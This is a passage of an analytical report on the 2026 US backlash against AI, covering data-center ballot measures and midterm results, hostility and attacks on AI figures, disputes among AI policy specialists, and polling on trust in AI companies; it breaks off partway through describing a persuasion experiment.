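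In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Nearly half went to support Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. This was the most the industry spent on a competitive race. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

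Opponents of data centers were also well funded. Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). This category is broader than super PAC spending, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but the AI industry clearly did not dominate political advertising on the issue.

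### The November results

Supporters of restricting data centers won almost every local vote on the issue. Lundry counted 47 measures in ten states, of which supporters won 46, usually by a wide margin. Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, counted 40 wins in 41 measures. The table gives the average percentage of the vote for restrictions in Lundry's count. It leaves out one measure, in Perry, Ohio, that set financial conditions for large data centers seeking tax breaks.

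| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centers | 10 | 81 |
| Decision on a specific project | 6 | 79 |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74 |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 |
| General planning rule that did not mention data centers | 5 | 51 |

The results suggest that voters object to data centers themselves more than they want new planning rules. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure that required reviews of large industrial projects but did not mention data centers. However, only about 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, and many of these towns held a vote because residents had already organized against a project. The towns are therefore not a fair sample of the country, although the national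 polls found similar opposition.

Candidates who campaigned against data centers also won important races. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium, and James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end the tax exemption. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points with ads that called Husted "the face of data centers". Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause construction. Georgia Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates the state's utilities, after winning two of its seats in November 2025 in a campaign about power bills.

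Democrats won both chambers of Congress and at least five governorships from Republicans. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) emphasizes the revolt in its title but also lists other reasons to expect a Democratic victory, including high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party.

### Did voters punish AI's supporters?

Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). When it published its count, 15 House Republicans had lost, and it classed 13 of them as boosters. Newsweek presents this as evidence that the AI industry lost the election too, but the figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, which Newsweek does not give.

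If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include about 12 on average, and 13 or more about 40% of the time. If only half were boosters, 13 of 15 would be unlikely to occur by chance, but it still would not prove that voters punished them for supporting AI. Republicans in competitive districts were likely to lose in a strong year for Democrats, whatever they thought of AI. A fair test would compare boosters and skeptics who had won similar districts by similar margins in 2024.

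Newsweek reports that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The figure reaches 60% only if it counts Darline Graham, whom Newsweek includes because of donations from AI boosters rather than a booster score. With only five senators, one person changes the result by 20 points, so neither percentage is very useful.

Stan cites a better comparison from Fortune, which looked at the closest races. Most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, including those backed by Public First. If voters had mainly been punishing allies of the AI industry, Republicans who favored stricter rules should have done noticeably better. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on data centers and still lost to Democrat Abdul El-Sayed.

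Estimates of how much data centers mattered to voters vary, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers at least a major factor in how they voted for Congress. But respondents could call any number of issues major factors, and 90% said the same of government corruption and 89% of the cost of living. In an October NBC poll, only 3% chose AI data centers as the single most important issue facing the country. Buchanan found that AI came last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes.

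The OpenAI-funded survey included an experiment on this problem. The pollsters asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if the answer was yes. In that half, 33% said "a lot" or "some". OpenAI has an interest in making the issue look small, but random assignment makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss. Many people will apparently say an issue influenced their vote unless the pollster first gives them the chance to say it didn't.

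Even the 33% probably includes many people whose vote did not change. A lifelong Democrat may sincerely say that data centers influenced their choice, even if they would have voted for the Democrat anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one, and they overwhelmingly voted for Republican candidates.

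Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, came closest to isolating the effect of data centers in an analysis of 1,540 counties in 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports that counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states. The pattern appeared in 14 of the 16 states.

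The kinds of places where developers tend to put data centers may have turned against Republicans for other reasons. In strongly Republican counties where developers had proposed projects but not yet built them, Humans First partly allowed for this by accounting for past voting, population, race and other differences, and found an additional shift of 1.1 points. In strongly Republican counties with large data centers, Republican vote totals fell by an additional 1.1%, while Democratic totals did not change significantly. This suggests that some Republicans stayed home or skipped the race rather than switching parties.

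The group acknowledges that none of this proves data centers caused the shift. The analysis could also underestimate the effect, because people far from any site may have voted against Republicans over their electricity bills. A stronger study would compare places where a developer announced a project with places the same developer seriously considered but rejected.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters punished Trump and his party for supporting data centers, but acknowledges that Democrats who featured the issue in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, making it harder for Democrats to stand out. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to try the message. Either way, the advertising figures do not support the claim that data centers won the election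 for Democrats.

An effect of one or two points could decide a very close race, but it can't explain Brown's five-point win in Ohio or the Democrats' gains across the country. Voters in both parties clearly dislike local data centers, but most seem to have chosen their members of Congress for other reasons.

### How a shared concern became a party position

Voters in both parties oppose local data centers, but their representatives in Congress are far apart. On Newsweek's five-point scale, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on the other four subjects: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security.

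President Trump is probably the main reason data centers became an election issue. He made them part of his economic program and signed an order to speed up their federal permits. In August he wrote that communities should reject them only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". Republicans in Congress who agreed with local opponents therefore had to contradict their party's leader. Democrats did not face this conflict and could add data centers to their criticism of high prices and corruption.

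Republican officials saw that data centers could hurt their candidates. In August a memo from the party's Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centers as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Husted sponsored a bill to protect households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers required, but it failed to pass. Abbott called for an audit of data center development in Texas. Both men had previously supported the industry, so their opponents could easily question their change of position.

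The divide was much less clear among candidates. Brookings cites a Washington Post analysis of their online posts from 2024 to 2026, which found that both parties had become negative about data centers, Republicans more so. Many candidates had no voting record to defend and could follow local opinion.

The governor's race in Pennsylvania suggests that the issue hurts whoever is in office. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, had generally supported data centers until his Republican opponent accused him of being too favorable to technology firms. Shapiro then imposed new rules on them and won another term. Democrats who take over as governors in Texas, Ohio and Georgia will soon have to decide on projects too, and Republicans could make the same accusation over every permit they approve.

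## Why has the argument over AI become so hostile?

Most of the hostility over AI is contempt or insults, and very little of it is violent. Contempt means treating people as if their opinions or lives did not matter, and an insult expresses that contempt in words. Harassment is repeated or coordinated abuse of a particular person. A threat is a statement of intent to hurt someone, and violence includes attacks on homes as well as on people. Opposition is not hostile in itself, as when a resident speaks against a data center at a hearing or a novelist sues an AI company.

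### Contempt, insults and threats

Some of the contempt comes from people who promote AI. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports that the chief executive of the London bank Standard Chartered apologized for saying it would replace "lower-value human capital" with AI. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours about "vice signaling" in Silicon Valley, a fashion among startups for boasting about the harm they might do. One of them, Mechanize, promises to automate all human labor, and another, Cluely, told its customers to "cheat on everything". These slogans may be mainly bids for attention, but people who expect to lose their jobs to AI have little reason to find them funny.

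Audiences have been rude in return. The students who booed pro-AI speakers at graduation ceremonies in May 2026 showed contempt, but it was mild and brief, and they had no microphone to reply with.

"Clanker" began as an insult for robots in *Star Wars* stories and spread on social media in 2025 as an insult for AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, used it to promote a bill about automated customer service. Some popular videos built around the word reused racist jokes from the era of segregation, with robots in the place of Black people. Although a chatbot can't take offense, those jokes still depended on contempt for real people.

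Both AI users and AI critics have been harassed. Ammaar Reshi, a designer who made a children's book with ChatGPT and Midjourney in December 2022, told TIME he had received death threats and messages encouraging self-harm. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, and The Verge reported that harassers targeted her online in the following months.

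Companies have also faced threats. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it had itself warned the police about the man.

Individual cases don't show how common abuse is, because the worst posts are the ones people share. In *Online and Uncivil?*, Coe, Kenski and Rains (2014) had trained readers code more than 6,400 comments on a local newspaper's website for name-calling, vulgarity and similar features. They found incivility in about one comment in five, and frequent commenters were more civil than infrequent ones. The study covered general news before ChatGPT existed, so its figures don't measure incivility in arguments about AI. To find out whether those arguments have become more hostile, researchers would have to code random samples of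 posts from several years in the same way.

### The attacks of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data center in the Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson's child was at home, but nobody was hurt. CBS News reports that the police considered it an isolated, targeted attack and had not identified a suspect. The note suggests a motive, but nobody can say much about it until investigators identify the shooter.

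Opposition to data centers was widespread in the county but had not turned violent before the shooting, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Gibson continued to support the data center afterward. Protect Martindale Brightwood, a residents' group formed to fight the data center, condemned the shooting and said it would not let violence define the movement (Mirror Indy, 2026).

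Four days later, someone used an incendiary device to set fire to an exterior gate at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt in that attack either. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn down the building (Fortune, 2026). Federal prosecutors allege that he had traveled to the city to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). According to court filings, he wrote that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction" (Newsday, 2026).

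The man pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder. His lawyers called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been having an acute mental health crisis, but a judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

In July, a court heard that the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defense was not seeking this at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, where prosecutors would have to show enough evidence for a trial. At that point, no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

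Some accounts, including Sun's *AI populism's warning shots*, written within days of the events, mention a second attack on Altman two days after the first. The evidence for it is weak. San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) refers only to "possible shots fired" in the area. Police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun, and OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted the house.

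Groups that campaign against AI development quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI and Stop AI both said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). He had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there, according to the group's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The CEO of the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026).

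Social media users were less united. Sun writes that AI safety researchers, including some of Altman's harshest critics, mostly condemned the attack, while the reaction on Instagram was different. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a generational divide. Comments are a poor guide to how many people approve of violence, because those who are appalled may not post. Surveys can also exaggerate approval. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) found that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates, and that nearly everyone wanted people who committed such violence to be charged.

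Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (late April 2026) connects the attacks on Altman and Gibson to growing public resentment. But attacks are extremely rare even though resentment is very common. About 140 million American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and even if 100 of them had attacked someone over it, that would be fewer than one in a million.

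Threats are probably much more common than attacks, as they are in politics generally. In 2024, the US Capitol Police investigated 9,474 threats and other worrying statements, on all subjects, against members of Congress, their families and their staff. A few attacks can affect many people who were never targets, for example by making local officials afraid to vote on a data center.

### Why people become hostile

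Psychologists have mostly studied hostility in conflicts over political parties, wars and issues such as gun control. Their findings can suggest why people become hostile about AI, but these explanations need support from evidence about AI.

People are less willing to compromise on questions they see as matters of right and wrong. *Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Bauman and Sargis, 2005) found that the more strongly people moralized an issue, the more distance they wanted from anyone who disagreed. Groups divided on such an issue were also less cooperative and had trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling it. *No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) found that people with moralized attitudes opposed compromises and turned against politicians who made them.

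Some disputes over AI fit this pattern well. An illustrator who regards unlicensed training as theft will not accept a compromise that allows some of it, and may see a colleague who starts using an image generator as a traitor. In the emoji experiment, people gave up their own money to punish workers who had used AI. But most of the public seems open to compromise, since more Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. The Hollywood strikes, which were as bitter as any dispute over AI, ended in contracts that let studios keep using it. Moral conviction therefore explains the anger of committed opponents better than it explains public opinion as a whole.

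Sun argues that booing and online abuse, like the protests against data centers, come from people without influence using whatever leverage they have. When American factories introduced new machines in the 20th century, managers often had to negotiate with a union, which could demand safer work or higher wages in return. Most office workers today have no union. Sun thinks they instead express their anger through online campaigns against individuals and, in extreme cases, violence.

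A dispute at Samsung offers some support for this. The company's workers in South Korea threatened to strike for a larger share of the profits from AI chips, then reached a deal with the company. The workers were angry, but they had someone to negotiate with. But Sun's account of the factories is a little too peaceful, because many American companies fought unions fiercely before accepting them. In 1937 police killed ten demonstrators near a Chicago steel mill whose owner refused to recognize a union.

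Powerlessness also can't explain hostility from powerful people, such as the investors and officials who mock critics of AI. It doesn't fit the Indianapolis case very well either, because opponents of the data center could attend hearings and the target was a local councilman. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing towns that let residents vote on a data center with similar towns that did not, and checking whether officials in the second group received more threats.

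Powerful and powerless groups alike are suspicious of their opponents' motives. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) surveyed Israelis, Palestinians, and American Democrats and Republicans. Each group thought its own members acted out of love for their side and its opponents acted out of hatred. Democrats and Republicans judged their opponents' motives more generously when paid for accurate answers, so some of the suspicion seems to be a correctable habit.

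A dispute between OpenAI and a small advocacy group called Encode shows how suspicion can grow. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Elon Musk and wanted to know whether he was funding its critics. In 2025 a sheriff's deputy went to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and served him with a subpoena for material that included private messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI said it was making a normal inquiry into who was funding the opposition, while Calvin saw an attempt to intimidate a critic. Suspicion is sometimes fair, because companies do stand to make fortunes from light regulation and advocacy groups do have wealthy donors.

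Social media platforms may reward outrage. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that, in more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "evil" or "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. However, *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) found that the pattern was inconsistent in other sets of tweets. The theory predicted retweets no better than a deliberately absurd one based on how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared.

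Social media algorithms may also contribute to the hostility. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for users with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. The same could easily happen with posts about AI. But algorithms can't explain why AI attracts so much more anger than other new products on the same platforms, and some of the hostility occurs offline, at graduation ceremonies and planning meetings.

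Extreme predictions make it harder to tolerate the other side, because each side can see the other as willing to let people die. Someone who believes that AI has even a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth can calculate an expected loss of 80 million lives, and almost any sacrifice made to stop AI looks small in comparison. Supporters can reason the same way about the lives AI might save. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

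Predictions of mass unemployment are less extreme but more personal. Sun writes that many young people already saw grift, cryptocurrency and sports betting as their only ways to get ahead, and now hear that AI is why they can't find a job. Yet high stakes alone seldom make people hostile. Many Americans are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but presumably nearly all of them still go to work as usual.

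Distrust of older technology companies probably carries over to AI companies too, as Nathaniel Persily suggested to The Atlantic. Sun finds that many opponents put OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech" and don't know how the two companies' policies differ. An AI company may therefore face anger it did nothing to cause. But people in Asia and Latin America use many of the same social media platforms and are more excited about AI, so experience with those platforms does not turn people against AI everywhere. Distrust of companies also can't explain the abuse directed at ordinary chatbot users.

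### Quarrels among specialists

People who work on AI policy often attack each other's motives. Some researchers focus on present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and the copying of artists' work. Others, usually associated with "AI safety", focus on the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Accelerationists want AI to develop faster because they expect it to cure diseases and make everyone richer.

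Researchers who study present harms often suspect that talk of extinction serves the industry. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two coauthors replied that the letter spread fear and hype about imaginary future machines and ignored companies already exploiting workers and taking data. The letter's supporters could fairly answer that they were asking those same companies to pause their training.

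Some safety researchers have been equally dismissive. In early 2025, when Sun told people in the field about being interested in AI's effects on work, one replied, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." Sun thinks the field spent years on extinction risk while neglecting jobs and mental health, and now has to make up for it. Some safety groups have allied with unions, religious conservatives and environmentalists, but others fear that these allies will use up limited political attention on less serious problems, such as, in Sun's example, data centers' water use.

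Much of this quarrel depends on whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about catastrophic risks, and others read about present harms or AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Participants generally worried more about present harms, whatever they had read. The result suggests that campaigners can raise both subjects with the public, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true with legislators or donors, who have limited time and money.

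Accelerationists tend to accuse their opponents of fearing progress. Sun says "doomer" has become one of the lowest-status labels in startups and venture capital, where people use it for anyone who would slow AI down. In the accelerationists' view, the doomers of earlier centuries would have prevented the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone farming. Sun says Andreessen and David Sacks have also helped persuade many on the American right that concern about AI safety is a form of "woke" regulation. Linking AI safety to the older fight over "wokeness" is misleading, since Steve Bannon and other Trump allies have also demanded safety tests.

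In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen gives a more careful account of critics' motives. He compares them to the "Baptists" and "bootleggers" who supported banning alcohol in the United States. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful, while the bootleggers expected to profit from selling it illegally. His bootleggers are executives who want regulations to protect them from competitors. Some executives may well want that, but the same reasoning applies to an investor who owns shares in AI companies and opposes regulating them. The comparison also doesn't show whether the sincere critics are right about AI.

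"Doomer" is less of an insult inside the leading AI companies, where many researchers share the fear and where pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have made safety work respectable. It hurts more in journalism and politics. Sun has heard senior media figures dismiss reporters on Tarbell fellowships, which support journalism about AI, as mouthpieces for Anthropic. A donor's identity can't show whether an article is accurate, though readers may reasonably want to know who funds a journalist.

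Some of the suspicion has a real basis. Sun has met influential people in AI who say they are indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, or would even prefer AI to take over. One was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the world. Sun stresses that such views are rare, and the remarks were private and may have been partly for show. But anyone who hears about them will find it harder to believe that the industry wants what is best for people.

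### Does alarming rhetoric cause violence?

After the attack on Altman's home, some commentators blamed people who warn that AI could cause extinction. In the title of an essay listed in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Jordan Schachtel accused "AI doomers" of building a radical ideology that their followers were now acting on. The newsletter also describes an anonymous accelerationist's complaint that people worried about extinction condemn violence mainly because it doesn't work, which is different from not wanting it.

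That complaint fits some of the statements but not others. The researcher David Krueger denounced violent attacks and added that they would backfire. Nate Soares, who has written a book about extinction from AI, argued that such attacks make leaders feel it would be cowardly to give way. But PauseAI said that everyone, including Altman, deserves to be safe. A practical argument can also be useful alongside a moral one, because someone considering violence for a cause has probably already found a moral excuse for it.

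The case against alarming rhetoric is strongest when that rhetoric mentions force. In a 2023 TIME article, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an unauthorized data center with an airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, not encouraging private citizens to attack anyone, but an angry or unwell reader might disregard that distinction.

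Some general evidence suggests that aggressive language can affect people who are already aggressive. In *Fueling the Fire*, Kalmoe (2014) had Americans read political messages that used either neutral words or mild metaphors of fighting. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, but not on average. The experiment measured opinions, and very few people who express support for violence ever commit any.

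Experiments on AI messages give little reason to think that pessimism alone drives people to act. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a pessimistic statement made people no more willing to sign a petition. But signing a petition is very different from carrying out an attack, and an average across thousands of people can't rule out an extreme reaction in one of them. The Altman case doesn't settle the question either. The suspect's writings suggest that he feared extinction, but his lawyers say he was psychotic, and a jury may never have to decide which mattered more.

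Even if warnings slightly increase the risk of violence, the people who give them are not necessarily to blame. A newspaper that exposes a polluting company might anger someone into attacking the company's owner, but the public still needs to know about the pollution. Altman himself signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If just warning about extinction makes someone responsible for the attack on him, he is partly responsible too.

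Sun's position is more persuasive. Sun thinks people should have expected some violence, especially from the more inflammatory rhetoric, but does not blame AI safety writing or critical journalism for it. Sun also thinks there is more than one way to say something true. "AI might kill everyone" is a claim about the world that others can test or dispute. The suspect's essay, as Sun quotes it, went further by calling AI executives psychopaths who are almost nothing like ordinary people. Writers can leave out such language without weakening their arguments about risk.

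### What reduces hostility

Conversations with people who don't fit political stereotypes can reduce partisan hostility, at least briefly. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2025 with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants chose a political issue that mattered to them and explained their position. They then discussed it with a chatbot that played a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and position, which would be very difficult with human partners.

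Before the conversations, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer on average than the other party. The baseline was a conversation with a member of their own party who agreed with them. Compared with that, talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them reduced the gap by 5.3 points, mainly because they felt warmer toward the other party. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly because they felt cooler toward their own party. Participants also came to see the parties as closer together on the issue, especially after talking to a member of the other party who agreed with them, but they did not change their own positions.

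Nearly all the effects had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so people may not seek them out. Even a disagreeing opponent reduced hostility by about three points, but this result disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The reduction may have come partly from the chatbot's instructions to stay polite.

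Kim and colleagues measured feelings toward Democrats and Republicans, not toward people who use AI or refuse to. Using a chatbot with people hostile to AI would also be awkward, because the most hostile might refuse to take part. But human conversations that defy expectations should be easy to arrange, and campaigns against data centers already bring unlikely allies together.

Changes to social media feeds may also help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the posts that 1,256 volunteers saw on X during the 2024 election campaign. After ten days, people who saw fewer posts expressing extreme hostility toward political opponents felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. The method required no uncomfortable conversations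 and no cooperation from X. Like the chatbot experiment, however, the study concerned party politics rather than AI.

The best evidence about AI itself comes from the workplace studies, in which engineers who used AI hardly penalized colleagues for doing the same. Familiarity could explain this, but so could clear rules, because a person who follows an agreed policy on AI has nothing to hide. Neither familiarity nor clear rules would help someone whose job AI is about to replace, and that person would have good reason to stay angry.

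## What has the backlash done to trust in AI companies and their products?

Few Americans trust AI companies, and since 2024 Democrats have become more doubtful about them while Republicans have become less so. The backlash has done much less to stop people from using the products. Someone can distrust OpenAI's motives yet believe most of what ChatGPT tells them and use it every day. Public opinion doesn't show whether OpenAI deserves trust, which depends on how the company behaves.

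### Trust in the companies

Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024 and in February 2026 how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Both times, 59% had little or no confidence. But that share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties grew from one point to 12.

The change of president explains this result less directly than it explains confidence in the government. In 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans and Democrats doubted AI companies almost equally. If people doubted the companies mainly when the other party held power, as they do with the government, Republicans should have been much more doubtful. Democrats may have started to associate the companies with Donald Trump only after technology executives attended his inauguration.

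Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its survey with Bentley University, reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Trust fell more among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, than among Democrats or independents, though Republicans were still the most trusting of the three.

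Pew found that Republicans became less doubtful between 2024 and 2026, while Gallup found that they became less trusting between 2025 and 2026. Both can be right, because the periods differ. Republicans may have gained trust after Trump's election and then lost some of it. Gallup's question also covers every business that uses AI, including banks and hospitals, so it does not measure trust in AI developers alone.

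People seem to dislike AI companies more than AI itself. In July 2026, 23% of people in competitive congressional districts viewed AI companies favorably and 65% unfavorably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). In October, 46% of a national sample viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, according to the same progressive polling group's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain a 20-point difference in unfavorable views.

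In July, 65% of people in those districts also agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite", while 22% preferred a more positive statement. The hostile statement combined several accusations, including that executives sell addictive products and manipulate politics, so some people may have agreed with only part of it.

Many Americans want AI companies to limit how their products are used, but few trust those companies most with decisions about AI. In a February 2026 Morning Consult survey, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how others use their products, even if the government objects. When asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, only 14% chose AI companies, the same share that chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, and 25% were unsure (ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed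 to Set AI Limits* (2026)).

### Why does Anthropic rank above OpenAI?

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the 100 companies most visible to Americans. In May 2026, Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's party gap was one point. OpenAI had also ranked 68th in 2024, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), so division over the company grew while its rank stayed the same, as happened with Pew's total.

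In December 2025, the Harris Poll (2026) asked 6,226 people which companies had the best and worst reputations, and used their answers to choose the 100 companies to rank. Between 13 February and 3 March, 18,523 other people each rated two companies they knew on six dimensions of reputation, and Harris combined the ratings into a single score. About 325 people rated each company.

Axios (2026) lists a company's business prospects and relevance among the score's components, along with trust and character. A Republican might therefore rate OpenAI highly because it is growing quickly, without believing that it has good motives.

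With so few raters, the estimate of a small party gap is also imprecise. If 120 Democrats and 120 Republicans rate a company, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the party gap is about five points. On those assumptions, OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to be chance, but Anthropic's true gap could be anywhere from six points in one party's favor to four in the other's. Anthropic's small gap isn't unusual either, because the average among the ten highest-rated companies was 2.3 points, according to Axios (2026).

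A dispute with the Trump administration might explain Anthropic's high rank. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, risking a contract worth up to $200 million. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

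The timing makes this explanation weak. Harris had been collecting ratings for two weeks when Trump gave his order, and finished four days later. The dispute had reached the news a little earlier, but the ITIF survey found that two days before the order, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it and only 12% had heard a lot.

If the dispute had shaped Anthropic's reputation, Democrats should also have rated the company much more highly than Republicans did. In a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 4% with Hegseth, while 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic (Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026)).

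A better explanation may be that many Americans had never heard of Anthropic, and Harris asked people to rate only companies they knew. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found in March that 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic and 74% of OpenAI. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to know Anthropic. The Republicans who did know it may have been unusually interested in technology, and some probably used its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic's rank therefore reflects the opinions of a smaller and less representative group than OpenAI's does.

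Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so this poll can't show whether its reputation had improved. The dispute may have mattered more afterward. An analysis of online discussion between 20 February and 4 March scored sentiment toward each company from 0 to 100. After OpenAI signed its deal, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9, while OpenAI's fell by more than twice as much, from 55.5 to 49.3 (Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads*).

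### Does political distrust change what people believe?

People are less willing to believe a chatbot if they think it is biased against their party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by the political scientists DiGiuseppe and Robison, measured this effect in an experiment. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of conversation.

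Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- The control group read nothing.
- A second group read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, with no mention of a direction.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favored the side they opposed, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one.
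- A fourth group read the same warning and also learned about Sam Altman's political ties. Republicans saw him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and read about his donations to Democrats. Democrats saw him with Trump and read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund.

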